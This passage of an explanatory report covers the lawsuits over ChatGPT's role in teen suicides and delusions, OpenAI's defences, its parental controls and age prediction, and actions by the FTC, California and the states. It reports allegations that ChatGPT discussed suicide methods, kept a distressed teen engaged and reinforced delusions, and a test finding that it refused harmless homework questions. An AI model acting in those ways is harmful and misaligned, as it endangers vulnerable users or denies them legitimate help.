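The February change can't explain everything either, since the Raines allege that the chatbot was discussing methods by January. The instruction not to quit the conversation is more damaging to OpenAI. It may have been a reasonable way to avoid abandoning someone in distress, but the Raines can argue that it kept Adam talking to software when he needed a person. They cite a September 2025 letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately tell suicidal users that it is not human and direct them to someone they trust or a crisis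 line. That response is more helpful than a flat refusal, so the letter doesn't really support bringing back the 2022 rule.

The Raines also cite a statement OpenAI gave Reuters on the day they sued. A spokesperson said the company had "learned over time" that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The statement could help the Raines prove failure to warn, depending on when OpenAI learned of the problem.

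### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company promised to handle such cases with care and transparency. The Decoder reported that OpenAI accused the Raines of quoting selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore can't check either side's account of the chats as a whole.

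The Raines have to prove causation and either fault or, for strict liability, a defect. In California, the defendant's wrong generally must have been a substantial factor in the death, but it need not have been the only cause.

OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). This mainly bears on fault, because it suggests that ChatGPT had safeguards and that they often worked. It also bears on causation if Adam ignored good advice. The Raines had already alleged that the referrals were perfunctory and that the chatbot often gave no warning. Both accounts could be true, because a hundred referrals over seven months leave room for many conversations without one, and a referral does little good if the same reply also contains harmful information.

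OpenAI said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he began using it. This bears on causation, and the Raines can hardly dispute it, because their amended complaint quotes him as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But a person can be at risk for years and still die because of something that happened later. His history also supports the Raines' case on fault, because the more he disclosed, the more reason there was for ChatGPT to respond differently.

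OpenAI added that Adam had said he repeatedly reached out to people, including people he trusted, in the weeks before his death, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), which wrongly dates his death to 2024. This claim also concerns causation, and it weakens the allegation that the chatbot had cut him off from everyone else.

OpenAI argued that its terms barred users under 18 and any use for suicide or self-harm, and that users accepted ChatGPT at their "sole risk", according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The age rule was probably narrower, since OpenAI's published terms let teenagers use ChatGPT with a parent's permission. The argument is partly about fault, because it shifts blame to Adam. It is also about causation, because OpenAI blamed his misuse for what happened, as Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI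 Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*.

This looks like OpenAI's weakest point. A maker generally has to design for misuse it can foresee, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. California also lets minors, or their heirs, disclaim most contracts. It is awkward for OpenAI to fault a user for bringing up suicide when it had instructed ChatGPT, in its Model Spec, to keep such conversations going.

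The Raines' lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's answer "disturbing" in a statement to CNBC and said the company had ignored "all of the damning facts" the family had put forward.

### From one case to 33

On November 6, 2025, two law firms that had represented Garcia filed seven more suits against OpenAI in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Four concern the deaths of Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joe Ceccanti, 48, and Joshua Enneking, whose age the lawyers gave as 32 in one passage and 26 in another. The plaintiffs in the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, survived and allege that ChatGPT caused delusions. Only Lacey was a minor, so age checks and parental controls would not have protected the other six.

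A week later the firms asked for one judge to hear all seven cases and the Raines'. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which Edelson's firm also represents, in a later case. The Raines had reason to object because their case was the oldest and coordination would pause it. Edelson's firm also stood to lose some control to the firms that had made the request.

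Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition for coordination on February 3, 2026. Sources differ on how many cases this covered. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists 12, including the Raines'. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) gives 10 for the initial batch approved by the Judicial Council, which runs the coordination system. Both numbers could be right, since the council's approval was a separate step. The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431.

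Murphy decided only that the cases shared enough questions to go before one judge, and he paused them until that judge took over. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) was therefore premature in calling this the case that will rewrite AI product liability law.

OpenAI said around then that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases. Judge Ethan Schulman took over the proceeding and in August 2026 appointed lead lawyers to handle the work common to all the cases. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the firms behind the November suits, announced three more, including one by the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted five private complaints in one week that month, along with eight by states. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's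 Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) gave the total of 33 coordinated cases.

### The Connecticut murder-suicide

Two suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court, and its case is among the 12 that Murphy coordinated. About three weeks after the bank sued, Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, including that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him.

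OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second suit because the first was already under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that the state case might not settle the federal one, because whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. He did not rule on the merits of either claim.

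The bank's case, unlike the Raines', tests whether a chatbot maker has a legal duty to people its users might hurt. OpenAI can't easily blame Adams for misusing ChatGPT or hold her to terms that Soelberg accepted. But it can argue that Soelberg's crime was the legal cause of her death, and the bank would probably have to show that OpenAI could have foreseen violence of this kind.

### Product or service?

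Strict product liability covers products, not services. OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, and The San Francisco Focal still described the issue of whether it is a product or a service as central on December 1, 2026. The families respond that OpenAI's deliberate design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. The Raines hedge slightly, calling GPT-4o a "mass-market product and/or product-like software".

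Character.AI made a similar argument in Garcia's case, and Conway accepted it only for ideas and expressions. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, about social media, explains why the law separates products from services. Companies generally do not mass-produce services, and service providers usually deal directly with the customer, which makes negligence easier to prove. Under the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, software or electricity can count as a product when people distribute and use it much like physical goods.

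ChatGPT has some features of a service. It runs on OpenAI's servers, the company can change it at any time, and each user gets different text. But nobody at OpenAI writes the replies, and by August 2025 the company was distributing the same software to more than 700 million people a week. The families seem to have the better argument given the reason for the distinction between products and services, because a parent would struggle to find out how OpenAI trained a model, while a client can often find out what an accountant did wrong. OpenAI's position is stronger where the alleged defect is what ChatGPT wrote.

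Early in the litigation, the families may only need to allege that ChatGPT is a product. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a California judge tentatively let a product claim over the Uber app proceed because the court had to accept the plaintiffs' description of the app as true.

If ChatGPT is a service, the Raines lose their two strict liability counts but can still try to prove negligence. If it is a product, they don't have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Under California's risk-benefit test, once they show that ChatGPT's design caused the harm, OpenAI has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI could still dispute causation and argue that the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT wrote.

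Coordination makes the answer matter more, because one judge can decide the question for all the cases. Murphy also assigned any appeals to the First Appellate District, a state appeals court. A published decision from that court would bind trial judges throughout California, unlike Conway's order or the Uber ruling.

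## Parental controls, age checks and government action, September 2025 to December 2026

OpenAI adopted weaker versions of several measures the Raines had demanded before any court had ruled on them. It introduced parental controls on September 29, 2025, about a month after the family sued, and began estimating users' ages in January 2026. Character.AI went further and stopped minors from chatting freely with its characters. Independent testers have found serious gaps in OpenAI's measures. Nine states have sued OpenAI, largely over what it told the public about safety.

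Here is how the Raines' main demands compare with the measures described in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which announced a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17:

| The Raines' demand | OpenAI's measure by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Verify users' ages | Software estimates age. OpenAI mostly asks for proof from adults who want teen protections removed. |
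| Offer parental controls | Available if a parent and teen both agree to link accounts |
| End conversations about self-harm methods | ChatGPT can end a conversation over violence to others. The help page mentions no equivalent for self-harm. |
| Tell parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts | Alerts for linked accounts only, after human review |
| Warn about psychological dependency | Break reminders and notices that ChatGPT is AI |
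| Submit to quarterly independent audits | No announced equivalent. OpenAI publishes some of its own test results. |

The Raines also wanted parental consent for minors. OpenAI's rules require it, but OpenAI does not check for it at signup, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media.

OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT not to end conversations with users in distress. Now that ChatGPT ends some conversations over violence, the company can't easily argue that ending conversations automatically is impractical.

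### How the parental controls work

To link their accounts, a parent sends the teen an invitation by email or phone number, and the teen has to accept it. Teens can also invite a parent. Either can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI notifies the parent if the teen does so. Reuters' report on the launch mentioned the Raines' lawsuit, but OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) did not.

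Linking automatically reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. The parent can turn that filter off, but the teen can't. The parent can also:

- block ChatGPT during set "quiet hours"
- turn off voice mode, image generation or memory, the feature the Raines blame for deepening their son's dependence
- stop OpenAI from using the teen's conversations to train its models
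- start new chats in a tutoring mode, an option OpenAI added later

Memory and training are normally on by default, and quiet hours are off. A parent who only links accounts therefore gets the content filter and the alerts, but no time limit.

OpenAI's alerts to parents start with software that looks for signs that a teen may be thinking about self-harm. A small team of trained people then reviews what it finds. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. The parent learns what kind of concern it is but does not get a transcript. OpenAI acknowledged that there would be false alarms but said it would rather alert parents than stay silent.

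OpenAI has since added alerts about disordered eating and about accounts it closes over violence. It is also gradually introducing alerts for conversations that ChatGPT ends over violence.

### Do the alerts reach parents?

The most thorough test so far suggests that parents should not count on ChatGPT's alerts. Between July and September 2026, Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched on August 18 and half after. In one experiment, testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent account. They then explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent account received an alert.

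OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. That could explain some of the missing alerts but not all, because some of the accounts had been linked for longer. The delay is also a serious limitation, since a parent may link accounts because something seems wrong that day.

Accounts that testers used for weeks produced four alerts. Two came before the August launch, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on those topics. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. Four alerts are too few to establish that, but the missing and late alerts are a problem whatever the explanation.

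After the launch, ChatGPT's replies got worse on some measures and better on others. On 201 prompts that psychiatrists said called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. On suicide and self-harm prompts, it fell from 88% to 77%. The share encouraging the teen to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, and ChatGPT refused all the romantic and sexual roleplay requests in the main tests. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused these changes. Common Sense Media rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, though the group had advised OpenAI on the original controls and called them a good starting point.

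An earlier test, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to write prompts in a child's voice, refined them automatically and had people enter them through a linked child account. Parents received occasional alerts about physical harm, pornography and health, but none about fraud, hate speech, malware or privacy. OpenAI had promised alerts about self-harm, not fraud, so those gaps matter less than the finding that ChatGPT often refused harmless questions, such as anatomy homework, without telling parents. Such refusals give teenagers a reason to leave the teen version.

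A teen can easily get around the parental controls by opening a second account with another email address or using ChatGPT without logging in, experts told Consumer Reports. The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, tested the first version of the controls in November 2025 with a simulated teen account. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* reports delayed enforcement, risky content and weak age checks. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* quotes the institute as calling the protections "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent". Some of these findings may be out of date, but linking accounts is still optional.

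### Age prediction

Age prediction software uses account and usage signals to estimate whether a user is under 18. It matters most for teenagers who enter a false birth date. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and usage patterns over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user discusses.

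OpenAI says the system defaults to the safer teen experience when it is not confident about a user's age. The account stays open. If the system moves an adult into the teen version by mistake, they get an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a birth date or an age estimate but not the images. Once an adult has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age predictions on the account.

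That default does not help when the system confidently mistakes a minor for an adult. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the system classified about 12% of minors as adults. It also reported that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so about 12 million of them would lack teen protections at that rate. The 12% figure appears to date from early 2026, and the system may have improved since.

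Age detection also misclassifies some adults as teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teen version who saw the identity check as an invasion of privacy. OpenAI can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but only better signals would reduce both.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to sort users by age. NDTV noted that the company planned an "adult mode" with mature content for early 2026, which would have made misclassifying a minor as an adult more serious. OpenAI has since postponed that mode indefinitely.

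Common Sense Media tried to trigger the system on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle-school homework, puberty and summer camp, and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts into the teen version. A week may be too short for software that relies on patterns over time. Even so, the result seems inconsistent with a policy of choosing the safer experience when in doubt, since the testers had given clear reason to doubt that they were adults.

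### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours of it a day and planned to lower that limit. Minors could still use characters to make things such as videos and stories. The company attributed the decision partly to questions from regulators and recent news reports, and said it would check ages with its own software and outside services, including Persona.

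This came close to the adults-only service that Garcia had called a feasible safer design. It is stronger than OpenAI's measure because it doesn't require a parent to link an account or software to detect a crisis. But it relies on age checks, so a teenager whom the software misclassifies as an adult keeps full access.

### The Habib case

Most of the best-known suits concern conversations from before these measures existed. But in the suit over Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old in Lebanon, the alleged conversations date from March and April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and age prediction.

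His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law say that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's safeguards are insufficient, that it is designed to maximize engagement, and that developing minds are not equipped to handle it. His father questions why a company should let a chatbot talk to children at all.

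If the account is accurate, the alerts may be poorly suited to catching this kind of conversation. Signs that a teenager is in danger trigger the alerts, but a long discussion of whether life is worth living may contain few such signs until late. A content filter aimed at gore, roleplay and viral challenges might not help either.

None of this has been tested in court. In its announcement, Tech Justice Law does not mention whether Mathias had given his real age, whether OpenAI had placed him in the under-18 experience or whether he had linked his account to a parent's. The case is about failed safeguards if he had a linked teen account, but mainly about age checks if he had registered as an adult. The lawyers cite a police investigation that found no family or emotional cause for his death. That removes some alternative explanations but does not prove that ChatGPT caused his death.

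The Raines' evidence may also help the family less because it concerns GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew that model from ChatGPT in February 2026, so a later model probably wrote the replies.

### The FTC's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on September 11, 2025. A month earlier, Jeff Horwitz had reported for Reuters that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta said it had removed the passages that allowed this. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) recounts that one FTC commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, had already called for a study of such chatbots and children's mental health.

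The FTC (2025) sent 6(b) orders, which are demands for information, to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Instagram belongs to Meta, so the seven orders covered six corporate groups. The FTC can issue these orders without accusing a company of breaking the law, because Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it carry out broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

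The agency asked how the companies:

- make money from users' engagement
- develop and approve characters
- test for harm before and after release, and reduce it, especially for children
- inform users and parents about risks and intended audiences
- enforce their own age limits and other rules
- use or share personal information from conversations

Several of these questions, particularly those about testing before release, cover what the families' lawyers also want to learn. But companies' answers to 6(b) orders are not normally public, so the families cannot simply wait for them.

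The inquiry does not appear to have led to a published report yet, which is not unusual. In December 2020, the FTC ordered social media and video companies to answer similar questions, and it did not publish its findings until September 2024.

### California's companion chatbot law

California acted faster. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. That definition could include ChatGPT, although OpenAI sells it as a general assistant. Companies that run such chatbots must:

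- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours in a continuing interaction, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from showing those minors sexually explicit images or urging them to engage in sexual conduct
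- report each year, from July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention

People harmed by a violation can sue for a court order and for either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This gives families a claim that does not depend on whether a chatbot is a product. They would still have to connect their injury to the violation.

SB 243 is much narrower than the Raines' list. It does not require age verification, parental consent or alerts to parents, and its duties toward minors apply only when a company knows the user is a minor. Courts may have to decide whether OpenAI "knows" a user's age when ChatGPT has acknowledged that age in a reply but the account still lists the user as 19.

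The three-hour rule could also prove weak. Common Sense Media saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in very long single chats, and none in three-hour sessions that testers split across several chats. Whether that complies with the law may depend on whether separate chats count as one continuing interaction.

### The states sue OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits, each in its own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix pointed out that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) called the effort bipartisan, but only one of the eight attorneys general, Arizona's, is a Democrat, according to the newsletter Platformer's *Eight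 States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving consumers. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it could encourage self-harm, reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. They say the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ falsely reassured consumers, as did an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

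The families' claims center on what ChatGPT did to a particular person. Garcia's deception claim against Character.AI, for instance, was largely about characters that told her son they were real. The states focus on what OpenAI told the public. Under consumer protection laws, they generally have to show that those statements were likely to mislead people. They don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused anyone's death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. Free speech is also a weaker defense against the states' claims, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

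OpenAI can still argue that words such as "safe" are too vague to be false, or that it disclosed the limits of its safeguards. Its 2025 announcement of parental controls, for example, warned that they were not foolproof. The age ratings and specific promises therefore look like better evidence for the states than general statements about safety.

The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values. That request has little to do with what OpenAI told parents, and a judge may be reluctant to grant it under a consumer law.

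OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and safeguards for teenagers. It conceded that no system is perfect and said it wanted state policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". That argument about regulation is reasonable but does not rebut the accusation of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told consumers and what it knew at the time. Advertising the new protections is also risky for OpenAI, because the states can now compare its descriptions with the test results.
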